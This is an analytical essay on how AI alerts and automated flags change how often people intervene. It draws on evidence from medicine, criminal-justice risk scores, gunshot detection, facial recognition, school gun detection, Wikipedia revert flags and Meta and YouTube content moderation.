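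In some of the trials, doctors could check a worrying trace by testing a small sample of the baby's blood, which should have ruled out some of those false alarms. The results did not appear to differ where this test was available, so either it ruled out few false alarms or doctors often operated anyway. The machine may also affect labor itself. Women attached to it can't move about freely or use a birthing pool, and if that makes labor harder, some of the additional operations may not result from how doctors read the trace.

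### Mammograms and polyps

In breast screening, AI so far seems mainly to have helped radiologists choose which women to recall for further tests. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomized more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found considerably more cancers while recalling only slightly more women, so a larger share of those recalled had cancer. However, some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness, in which case the improvement is smaller than it looks.

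Colonoscopy is a less clear case. AI can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and randomized trials have generally found that doctors then detect more of the growths that can become cancerous, mostly small ones. They also remove more harmless tissue. This is partly another effect of supply, since the software points out spots the doctor would have missed. But removing a small polyp takes little extra time, and doctors often can't tell for certain by eye that it is harmless, so a false alarm can easily lead to a removal. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm on a mammogram by looking again, without touching the patient.

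### Evidence that people act to avoid blame

Virginia's judges gave some of the most direct evidence about fear of blame. Many of them told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who worries about this will tend to jail too many people, and a low risk score offers some protection from blame because the judge can point to it if the person released reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

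The results of Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders fit the hypothesis surprisingly well. From July 2001, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, while a low score left the range unchanged. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34 percent longer. But across everyone convicted of rape, incarceration and sentence lengths fell after the score was introduced, even though the policy could only authorize harsher punishment. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a high score as permission to be lenient. They may also have concluded that low-scoring offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, though the score only ranked offenders and gave no probability of reoffending. Sex offenders made up 3 percent of the felony cases, so the finding needs support from other evidence.

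Some of that support comes from Kentucky. Albright looked separately at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed court dates. The share of lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points when judges began receiving the recommendations. Because judges hardly need software to recognize these people as low risk, better information can't plausibly explain the rise, but obedience to the legislature could.

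Wrong advice can change decisions too. Albright recounts a study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used errors in calculating sentencing guidelines to measure the guidelines' influence. When an error made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. The errors contained no information about the defendant, so this is a clear example of advice changing severity regardless of its accuracy. The result doesn't show why judges followed the errors, because they could have done so either from trust in the guidelines or from fear of departing from them.

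The evidence for defensive behavior is stronger when the advice is to hold back than when it is to act. Judges in Dane County imposed cash bail more often when they saw a recommendation to do so, but they may have believed the recommendation was right. Just before an election, elected judges more closely followed advice to detain, which is a better sign of self-protection.

In hospitals, fear of legal blame is a plausible motive for intervening, but it is harder to show. A fetal monitor leaves a paper trace that a lawyer could later use against a doctor who waited, whereas listening at intervals leaves no continuous recording. The trials in Cochrane's review did not measure whether doctors considered this. One trial compared continuous with intermittent use of the monitor, which leaves a trace either way. If fear of the trace explained the extra caesareans, the two groups should have had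 similar rates. Women monitored continuously had 29 percent more caesareans, but the uncertainty range runs from 16 percent fewer to 97 percent more, so the trial can't show whether fear of the trace was the cause.

The Colorado social workers had much less reason to protect themselves. They faced no professional repercussions for ignoring the score, and each team had to decide unanimously, so no individual had to answer for a decision alone. If people obey alerts because they fear blame, one would expect these workers to feel free to disregard a high score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before.

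## AI detection alerts in policing and security

Gunshot sensors, face-matching cameras and weapon detectors produce new reports, whereas the social workers in Colorado chose among reports that other people had already made. Each new report can bring an armed officer to a street or a school, where the officer may find nobody, or may stop, search, arrest or use force on someone. Interventions can therefore rise simply because there are more reports.

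### From a loud noise to an armed response

Suppose microphones across a city pick up 20,000 loud bangs in a month, and 500 of them are gunshots. The software and its human reviewers alert police to 90 percent of the gunshots and 1 percent of the other bangs, such as fireworks and cars backfiring. When officers reach the site of real gunfire, they find a shell casing, a victim or a witness one time in five.

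| | Gunshots | Other noises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 500 | 19,500 | 20,000 |
| Alerts, each with a dispatch | 450 | 195 | 645 |
| Officers find evidence | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Officers find nothing | 360 | 195 | 555 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 30 percent of dispatches are to noises that were not gunfire, because other noises are much more common than gunshots. Officers find nothing on 86 percent of dispatches. If they stop one person on 2 percent of those, they stop 11 people a month who were near a noise but whom nobody can connect to it.

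An officer's decision whether to stop a pedestrian after a gunshot alert should depend on the chance that this pedestrian fired a gun. That chance may be only a few percent if the officer arrives several minutes later, even though there is a 70 percent chance that someone fired one.

Actual yields can be just as low. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 gunshot alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13 percent, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter*. Police judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not confirm or rule out shootings in the other 771. Officers spent 426.9 hours on alerts they did not confirm as shootings, about half an hour on each.

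VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025) compiles figures from other cities, where the share of alerts that produced evidence of gunfire ranged from 8 percent in an Indianapolis pilot to 43 percent in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The range may partly reflect how hard officers look, since some departments make only a quick check while others search on foot or bring dogs that can find shell casings.

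### What Chicago officers did with the alerts

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system from SoundThinking, until September 2024. When sensors picked up a bang, software classified it and estimated its location, and a SoundThinking employee listened to the recording before passing it on. Dispatchers then sent officers, giving the alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines what happened after 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded a probable gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 10.9 percent of the alerts with a known outcome. The table shows how many alerts led to a documented stop and what happened during those stops.

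| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| At least one pat-down | 825 | 1.6% |
| At least one search | 342 | 0.7% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 0.5% |
| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 0.3% |

Very few alerts led to a stop, but there were so many alerts that officers still stopped 1,740 people, or about 100 a month. When an alert led to a stop, officers patted someone down 78 percent of the time and recovered a gun 14 percent of the time. The true number of stops is probably higher, because the records often don't link a stop to the alert that prompted it.

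The office also found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert's number, and read a sample of 72. In 10 of the 72, officers cited the area's history of frequent alerts, rather than a particular alert, as a reason to stop someone or pat them down. One man had made an obscene gesture at passing officers and had something heavy in his sweatshirt pocket. The officers wrote that the many alerts and gang activity nearby made them think it could be a gun, but they found no weapon. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest.

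Under US law, being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but officers may count it among their reasons. They can cite the number of past alerts as evidence that an area is high-crime, which could lower their threshold for stopping anyone who lives there. If fireworks set off some of those alerts, the errors could keep contributing to stops for months.

It is harder to say whether the alert history caused any of these stops, because officers might have made them without ShotSpotter and written "high-crime area" instead. If the rate of 10 in 72 held for all 1,366 reports, there would be about 190 such cases in 17 months, but the sample included one report per district per quarter, so it doesn't represent the city proportionally.

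Alerts may also affect how much force officers use, because officers arrive expecting someone with a gun. In January 2024, three Chicago officers were responding to a ShotSpotter gunshot alert when one of them got out of the car, heard a loud bang and fired. The bang was a firework, according to COPA, the city's police oversight agency, and a juvenile was standing near a house. Nobody had used a gun against the officers. A 911 call about gunfire could have made them just as tense, and a single case can't show whether alerts make such shootings more common.

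### The company's reply

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert isn't false just because officers find nothing, since shooters leave, some pick up their casings, and witnesses may not cooperate. This is a fair point, and it is why 360 of the fruitless trips in the example above were to real gunfire. The company puts its false-positive rate at 0.5 percent, citing Edgeworth Analytics.

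The company's figure for false alerts is probably too low. VerBruggen notes that an accuracy analysis the company commissioned relied on errors reported by customers. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether they missed a gunman or a firework, so they have no error to report. The true rate of false alerts in Chicago could be anywhere between the company's figure and the roughly 90 percent of alerts that produced no evidence of a gun crime. It also makes little difference to someone officers wrongly stop whether the noise was a firework or a gun that somebody else fired.

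SoundThinking also says that the alerts led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims and 150 homicides that nobody reported to 911. Reaching even a fraction of those victims sooner would be a large benefit. But the Inspector General's list of outcomes includes only 242 homicides, so the company's figure would mean that nobody called 911 about most of them. People may have called after the alert, and dispatchers may not have opened a separate record.

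### Did gunshot alerts increase arrests?

*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) found that stops and arrests in Chicago clustered in time and place around both gunshot alerts and 911 calls about gunfire. The racial pattern was mostly similar for alerts and calls. This suggests that police respond to the two in much the same way. It doesn't show that alerts increase the total number of stops and arrests, because officers would have responded to some of the same gunfire without an alert.

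Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, come closer to answering that question. Chicago introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so they could compare changes in districts that had it with changes in districts that did not yet have it or never got it. Each day, the system added about 70 dispatches, which took up about 75 hours of officers' time. This doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response.

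Yet they found no significant change in total gun-related arrests. About 2.2 percent of alert dispatches ended in an arrest, compared with 3.5 percent of gun-related 911 calls in the same districts before ShotSpotter. The arrests from alerts may have replaced other arrests, or may have been too few to detect in the total.

After ShotSpotter began operating, dispatchers took 23 percent longer to find an available officer for urgent 911 calls, officers reached the scene 13 percent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 percent. The published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), gives nearly the same figures for calls unrelated to gunfire. The department had a fixed number of officers, so responding to ShotSpotter alerts left them less time for other calls.

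The timing of the delays supports this explanation. Dispatch slowed by 27 percent on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and by 14 percent on days when it had more. The police also opened data-analysis centers in many of the same districts around the same time, which could account for some of the change. But the centers would not easily explain why, within a district, each additional alert in a day was associated with a further six-second delay in dispatch, although days with more gunfire may also be busier in other ways.

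UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that after Chicago switched the sensors off, response times for urgent calls unrelated to gunshots fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that had had sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* argues that the analysis had no documented method and did not account for seasonal changes. The drop is also about twice as large as the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the sensors, so something else probably contributed.

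In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared areas of Detroit that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with areas that did not get it until October 2022. Gunshot-related calls rose by 322 percent, but the share of cases that police solved did not change significantly for any type of crime. Violent crime may have fallen by 6.5 percent, though the evidence for this is weak.

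Gunshot detection sends police to many more places and leads to some stops that would not otherwise have happened, but there is little sign that it increases arrests overall. A department with officers to spare might see a different result, because it could respond to every alert without neglecting other calls.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago had earlier tried to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in shootings. In 2013 its police began using the Strategic Subject List, a computer ranking of people by their risk of involvement in gun violence. The list was partly meant to prevent violence, since a high-ranked person might receive a warning or an offer of help.

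Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation compared 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicides did not fall measurably. Officers had received little guidance on how to use the list, and the researchers suspected that some used it to look for suspects after a shooting.

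That would change whom officers investigate without adding new evidence about the shooting itself. Another possible explanation is that the ranking picked out dangerous people better than the researchers' matching could, in which case people on the list would have more arrests even if officers ignored it. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019. The early version is far simpler than current software, but the study is still a useful warning that officers may treat a list meant for prevention as a list of suspects.

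### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition most. It made 962 arrests with the technology in the year to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Its total since deployments began was then over 1,400 and has since passed 2,100, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces scanned in the calendar year 2025.

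The Met also tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the number of arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the number of faces.

Results elsewhere vary widely. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) covers 22 deployments in Essex. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists each deployment separately, and the table shows the combined figures for four in the city center between December 19 and January 9. The South Wales figures come from *How does live facial recognition work and how many UK police forces use it?* (2026). The figures for the British Transport Police's trial at London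 railway stations come from the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | 3.5 million | not given | 1,010 | 29 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | 470,000 | not given | 173 | 37 |
| Greater Manchester, four deployments | 73,718 | 40 | 13 | 18 |
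| Essex, 22 deployments | 353,000 | 173 | 57 | 16 |
| South Wales, January–March 2026 | 230,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| British Transport Police pilot | 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only alert at the railway stations was wrong, but one false alert in 330,000 faces is about 0.0003 percent, the same rate the Met reports in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met had 10 false alerts in a year with 962 arrests, so at most about 1 percent of its alerts were wrong. As with the gunshot sensors, the share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many real targets pass by.

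Eight of those 10 people were Black. The Met says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. But if 40 percent of the people scanned were Black and errors were equally likely for everyone, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of 10 only about once in 80 times. The makeup of the watchlist could also contribute to the imbalance, because a false match requires someone on the list who looks similar.

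**Stops that do not end in arrest.** Arrest totals leave out many of the people officers stop, and a correct match is evidently not always a reason to arrest someone. In Essex, officers intervened after 143 of 173 alerts (83 percent) and made 57 arrests, so up to 86 interventions ended without one. The evaluators found no false positives, so these people were on the watchlist. In the four Manchester deployments, 13 alerts led to an arrest, 13 to another outcome and 13 to no action. Police confirmed at least 39 of the 40 alerts as correct.

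Officers in Manchester would have let nearly all of the people they stopped walk past without the cameras, because the watchlists held around 9,000 people and no officer could memorize that many faces. Some of the arrests might still have happened. Police looking for a rape suspect, for example, might have found the same person at home a month later, in which case the camera only sped up the arrest.

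Arrests for breaking court-imposed conditions are more likely to be ones that police would not have made without an alert, since nobody may notice the breach unless an officer happens to meet the person. They made up 37 of the 173 arrests in Croydon. Some people will think police ought to catch these offenses, particularly if the conditions protect a victim.

No published study appears to have measured whether live facial recognition raises a police force's total arrests. The Met says crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent from a year earlier, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of other changes. Comparing total arrests in Croydon and similar areas before and during the pilot would be a better start. The British government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial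 recognition technology* (2026). Requiring every force to publish the number of stops as well as arrests would make the effect easier to study.

### A canceled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, an AI system that scans the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. Police arrived and, according to the student's account in The Baltimore Banner, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the bag.

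People had already reviewed and canceled the alert triggered by a Kenwood student's bag of chips. According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, the school district's trained safety staff check each alert and notify the police only if they think it is real. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness.

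Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos and Triggers Police Detention* reports that the system sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff canceled it by 7:06. The principal reported it anyway at 7:17, and police arrived at around 7:23. The district and a company spokesperson both said the system had worked as intended. This was true in a narrow sense, since the software sent the alert for review and the reviewers judged it correctly. But the alert also went to the principal, who could bring in the police without the reviewers' approval.

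The accounts do not establish why the principal reported the alert. Missing the cancellation would be enough to explain it, but the threshold model suggests that a principal might call the police even after seeing one. If missing an armed attacker seems 1,000 times worse than calling the police for nothing, the threshold for calling is about a 0.1 percent chance that there is a gun, so a reviewer's cancellation would have to make the principal about 99.9 percent sure that there was none. Fear of blame for ignoring a warning would lower the threshold further.

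Calling the police over a false alert may also do more harm than the caller expects. The officers who came to Kenwood treated the student as possibly armed, although the district's reviewers had already concluded that he was not. Doubts about an alert can get lost as people pass it on, so the last person to receive it may respond more forcefully than the evidence warrants.

This was plainly expansion, because nobody would have called the police about a bag of chips without the software. The state's education inspector general later found that the alert was not racially biased, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. School officials concluded that staff needed retraining. To judge how often such cases occur, researchers would need counts of alerts, cancellations, police calls and real guns found from many schools. A school that finds one real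 gun may reasonably tolerate some false alarms, but it should know how many of them end with police pointing guns at a student.

### Alerts in cyber defense

Security analysts at companies and government agencies review alerts about possible break-ins to their computer networks. If an alert looks serious, an analyst can isolate a machine from the network or lock a user's account. AI systems increasingly sort these alerts, summarize the evidence and recommend a response.

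No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether this help makes analysts isolate machines or lock accounts more often. Better triage should spare some employees from losing access over a false alarm. But analysts could also intervene more often, because isolating a laptop may take one click, is usually reversible, and mostly disrupts someone else's work. An analyst who ignores a recommendation to isolate a machine may also have to explain that choice after a break-in.

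As in the earlier monitoring-room example, analysts could act on more alerts in total even if they act on a smaller share of them. In Chicago, gunshot alerts displaced other work because officers had limited time, but AI triage could let analysts review alerts they previously had no time for.

Security teams could test this with fairly little effort because their systems already log alerts and responses. They could give analysts past alerts with known causes and show the AI's recommendation for a random half of them, making some recommendations deliberately wrong.

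## Automated flags in content moderation

Wikipedia volunteers check each other's edits and undo, or revert, the ones they think are damaging. Between January 2019 and March 2020, volunteers on 23 language editions could turn on RCFilters, a tool that puts a colored mark beside suspicious edits in the list of recent changes. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured how much the mark itself changes the chance that an edit is reverted.

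### Edits on either side of a cut-off

A machine-learning system called ORES gives each edit a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the edit is damaging. RCFilters marks edits that score above certain cut-offs in yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). As with Virginia's risk score, cases just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike. Editors have little control over the exact scores their edits receive, so if volunteers revert many more edits just above the cut-off than just below it, the mark is very probably the reason.

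TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits within 0.03 of a cut-off and counted those that someone other than the original editor reverted within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia as 95 percent ranges.

| Mark | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

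The yellow mark roughly triples the chance of a revert and the orange mark nearly doubles it. The result for the red mark is less reliable because bots on some editions revert edits at the same score.

Differences between the edits can't explain jumps this large. The mark may bring more edits to volunteers' attention, since they can filter the list to show only marked edits. It may also persuade volunteers who would have looked anyway that a doubtful edit is bad, which makes them readier to act on it. The study can't separate these two effects.

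It also can't show whether RCFilters increased the total number of reverts. Volunteers have limited time, so they may review more edits just above a cut-off by reviewing fewer just below it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after ORES was introduced, but the numbers varied too much over time for them to detect an effect.

### Which editors the marks affected

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and volunteers tend to watch these unregistered editors closely. For edits scored near the cut-off for an orange mark, the mark raised the chance of a revert from 33.5 to 50.2 percent for unregistered editors and from 15.5 to 44.5 percent for registered ones. The mark therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups from 18 to 5.7 percentage points, even though ORES, the system that produces the marks, overestimates the damage that unregistered editors do.

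The result reverses when established editors are identified by whether they have a profile page, which committed editors usually create early on. Among registered editors near the yellow cut-off, the mark raised the chance of a revert from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for people without a profile page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for people with one. There was no detectable difference at the other cut-offs. The marks may make volunteers less suspicious of one group and more suspicious of another. In a summary also titled *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis notes that Wang and Zhu replicated much of the work and found that differences between Wikipedia communities may matter.

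### Better decisions or less scrutiny?

When a volunteer reverts a good edit, a third person sometimes notices and restores it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used these restorations as a sign that the revert was unfair. For unregistered editors, third people undid a slightly smaller share of reverts when the edit had an orange or red mark. The study detected no change for the yellow mark, or for registered editors without a profile page.

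The decline in restorations has been read as evidence that the marks help volunteers avoid wrongful reverts. But the person deciding whether to restore an edit may see the same orange mark, and would then have to disagree with both a colleague and the software. If that discourages people from restoring edits, wrongful reverts could become more common even as restorations become rarer.

The numbers also look different as counts. The table applies the estimates for the orange mark to 1,000 edits by unregistered editors.

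| | No mark | Orange mark |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that volunteers revert | 335 | 502 |
| Reverts that a third person undoes | 10 | 14 |
| Share of reverts undone | 3.1% | 2.8% |

A smaller share of reverts drew an objection, but more good edits may have been reverted in total. If the additional reverts were of edits nobody had looked at before, they would be no more doubtful than the rest. If volunteers had already looked at those edits and reverted the most obvious damage first, the additional reverts should be more doubtful and draw more objections.

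The decline is too small to establish whether the marked reverts were better, and for English Wikipedia the range for the orange mark includes a slight increase. Experienced volunteers could test this directly by judging a sample of reverted edits from both sides of the cut-off without seeing the marks.

### What a revert does to a newcomer

Wikipedia's number of active editors began to fall in 2007, while volunteers were adopting earlier software to find and reject bad edits quickly. *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013) describes research finding that desirable newcomers had become more likely to have an edit reverted since 2006, although their share of all newcomers had not changed. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013), which reports that research, identifies the tools for rejecting contributions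 as one cause of newcomers leaving. Wikipedia's rules also became harder for newcomers to change in those years, so the history can't show how much of the decline was due to the tools.

A revert takes a click or two and anyone can undo it, so a volunteer may reasonably see it as almost harmless. In the threshold model, both c and H then look tiny to the volunteer, who acts on weak evidence. But if a well-meaning newcomer gives up after a revert, H is larger than the volunteer thinks. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits that get a yellow mark.

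Reverting an edit can also improve people's later behavior. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite research in which people made better contributions to Wikipedia after a revert, and a study of Reddit in which people whose comments moderators removed were less likely to break the rules later. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) reports a similar benefit from automated moderation. Intervening more often can therefore lead to fewer cases later, partly because people learn the rules and partly because some leave.

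### When YouTube's reviewers went home

Wikipedia's volunteers make the final decision, but a platform can also let software act without human review. Suppose software flags 1,000 videos, of which 700 break the rules. If human reviewers remove 95 percent of those 700 and 5 percent of the other 300, they take down 665 videos correctly and 15 wrongly. Without reviewers, the platform can remove all 1,000, including 300 harmless videos, or leave them up and miss 700 violations. It can also raise the software's cut-off, so that fewer harmless videos are removed but more violations are missed.

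When the pandemic left YouTube with fewer reviewers in the spring of 2020, it chose to remove too much rather than too little. It took down 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That was about twice as many as in the first quarter, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

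Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that the number of videos YouTube restored rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about a quarter to about half, which is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without reviewers. These figures don't give the error rate, because people appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals, and those who did probably had better cases than those who didn't. People at home may also have uploaded more videos, which would account for some of the additional removals.

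Facebook relied more on software in the same period and removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech, but that total doesn't show how many a person would have left up.

None of this evidence shows that a flag makes human reviewers more willing to remove a video, because in 2020 the reviewers were absent and the company decided how readily the software should act.

### Fewer removals after Meta changed its settings

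Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead reduced its use of automated enforcement starting in January 2025. It estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the cut-offs on others. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on users' reports instead of searching for them itself.

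The next table shows how many posts or accounts Meta acted on, in millions. The figures come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) and EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

| | Jan–Mar 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 436 | 730 | 366 |
| Fake accounts | 631 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
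| Hateful posts | 7.4 | not given | 3.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 | not given | 5.1 |

Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, but the starting point, the last quarter of 2024, was unusually busy. Compared with a year earlier, spam removals fell by only 16 percent, and action against fake accounts rose by more than half. The declines of 54 percent for hateful posts and 35 percent for bullying are better evidence that the policy reduced intervention. However, Meta had also rewritten its rules on hateful posts, so some posts it used to remove no longer broke them.

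How often an automated system acts depends heavily on which mistake its owner wants to avoid. In 2020, YouTube was more worried about missing harmful videos than about removing harmless ones. Meta had the opposite concern in 2025 and used its detection software, which was still powerful, to act less often on several kinds of content.

As removals fell, violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this increase to changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta's estimate of how often people see such content, which it calls prevalence, was 0.06 to 0.07 percent at the end of 2024 and 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as high. This rise can't all be attributed to the policy, because Meta also changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples, and it says real-world events caused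 the latest increase.

### What the error figures leave out

By mid-2025 Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. The digital rights organization SMEX objected that a company makes fewer mistakes if it looks for fewer violations. This is a strong objection to a count of mistakes, because the count can fall when the company removes fewer posts. For example, if the error rate fell from 15 percent of removals to 10 percent and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by a third. To cut them by 75 percent, Meta would also have to remove over 60 percent fewer posts.

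A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta first reported its precision in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and about 92 percent on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day in total. These removals are less than 0.1 percent of everything people post, the figure Meta emphasizes, because people post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter.

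Precision covers only what Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many violations the company missed. A single average for each platform also hides differences between languages and between kinds of violation. If a system removes 900 spam posts with 20 mistakes and 100 political posts with 60 mistakes, its precision is 92 percent even though most of the political removals were wrong. The average also combines decisions by people with decisions by software, and separating them matters more as software makes more of the decisions.

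### Assisted reviewers and replaced reviewers

In early 2025 Meta used language models to help its reviewers, partly by removing posts from the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. This can raise the share of reviewed posts that reviewers take down, even if their judgment stays the same. If 300 of 1,000 queued posts break the rules and the model removes 500 harmless ones from the queue, the share that perfectly accurate reviewers take down rises from 30 to 60 percent. An auditor who looked only at that rate might conclude that the model had made reviewers harsher.

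Meta has since moved toward replacing reviewers with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, instead describes the 90 percent goal as the share of review requests that language models would handle for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta could reach that goal without cutting 90 percent of its reviewers, since the remaining requests may take longer.

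In Meta's tests, its new AI systems find 10 percent more violations than people do and make 13 percent fewer mistakes. The gains are larger for some kinds of content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that AI caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did and cut the mistake rate by over 60 percent. If people remove 100 such posts correctly and 10 wrongly, the AI would remove at least 200 correctly and fewer than 8 wrongly. The number of interventions nearly doubles because the AI detects more violations.

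According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), several Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems often remove harmless posts and handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. One said that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and another said that it had become hard to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

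These accounts and Meta's test results can both be true. A model could do better than people on average but worse in Turkish or on satire, and the employees would hear about the failures. Instagram's improved precision is evidence against a general collapse in accuracy. Outsiders would need results broken down by language and region to find out where the models fail. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have asked the company to publish its test results to show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

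Replacing reviewers also changes how mistakes spread. A reviewer who misreads a slang phrase misjudges the posts in one queue, and a colleague may read it correctly. A model can make the same mistake wherever the phrase appears. Ordinary software faults spread the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

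When a model acts without human review, fear of blame affects how people set the model's cut-off, which applies to every post, rather than how they judge each one.

Meta still has people make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. The account is already disabled by then, so it stays disabled if a rushed or unsure reviewer does nothing. In the earlier examples, doing nothing meant leaving the person alone.

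### Labels, demotions and suspensions

Besides removing a post or leaving it up, platforms can label it, show it to fewer people (called demotion), or suspend the account. A wrongful demotion does less harm than a wrongful removal, so under the threshold model a platform will demote posts it is not confident enough to remove, which would be expansion. But if demotion mainly replaces removals, it is substitution and makes moderation milder.

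Little direct evidence shows which of these happens more. Demotion is particularly hard to study because people often don't know their posts have been demoted, so they can't appeal. Meta's precision figures don't cover demotion. One Meta insider said that the language models "shadow-ban" harmless posts, meaning the models hide posts without telling the people who wrote them. If a platform replaced half its removals with three times as many demotions, its published removals and appeals would fall even though it was interfering with more posts.

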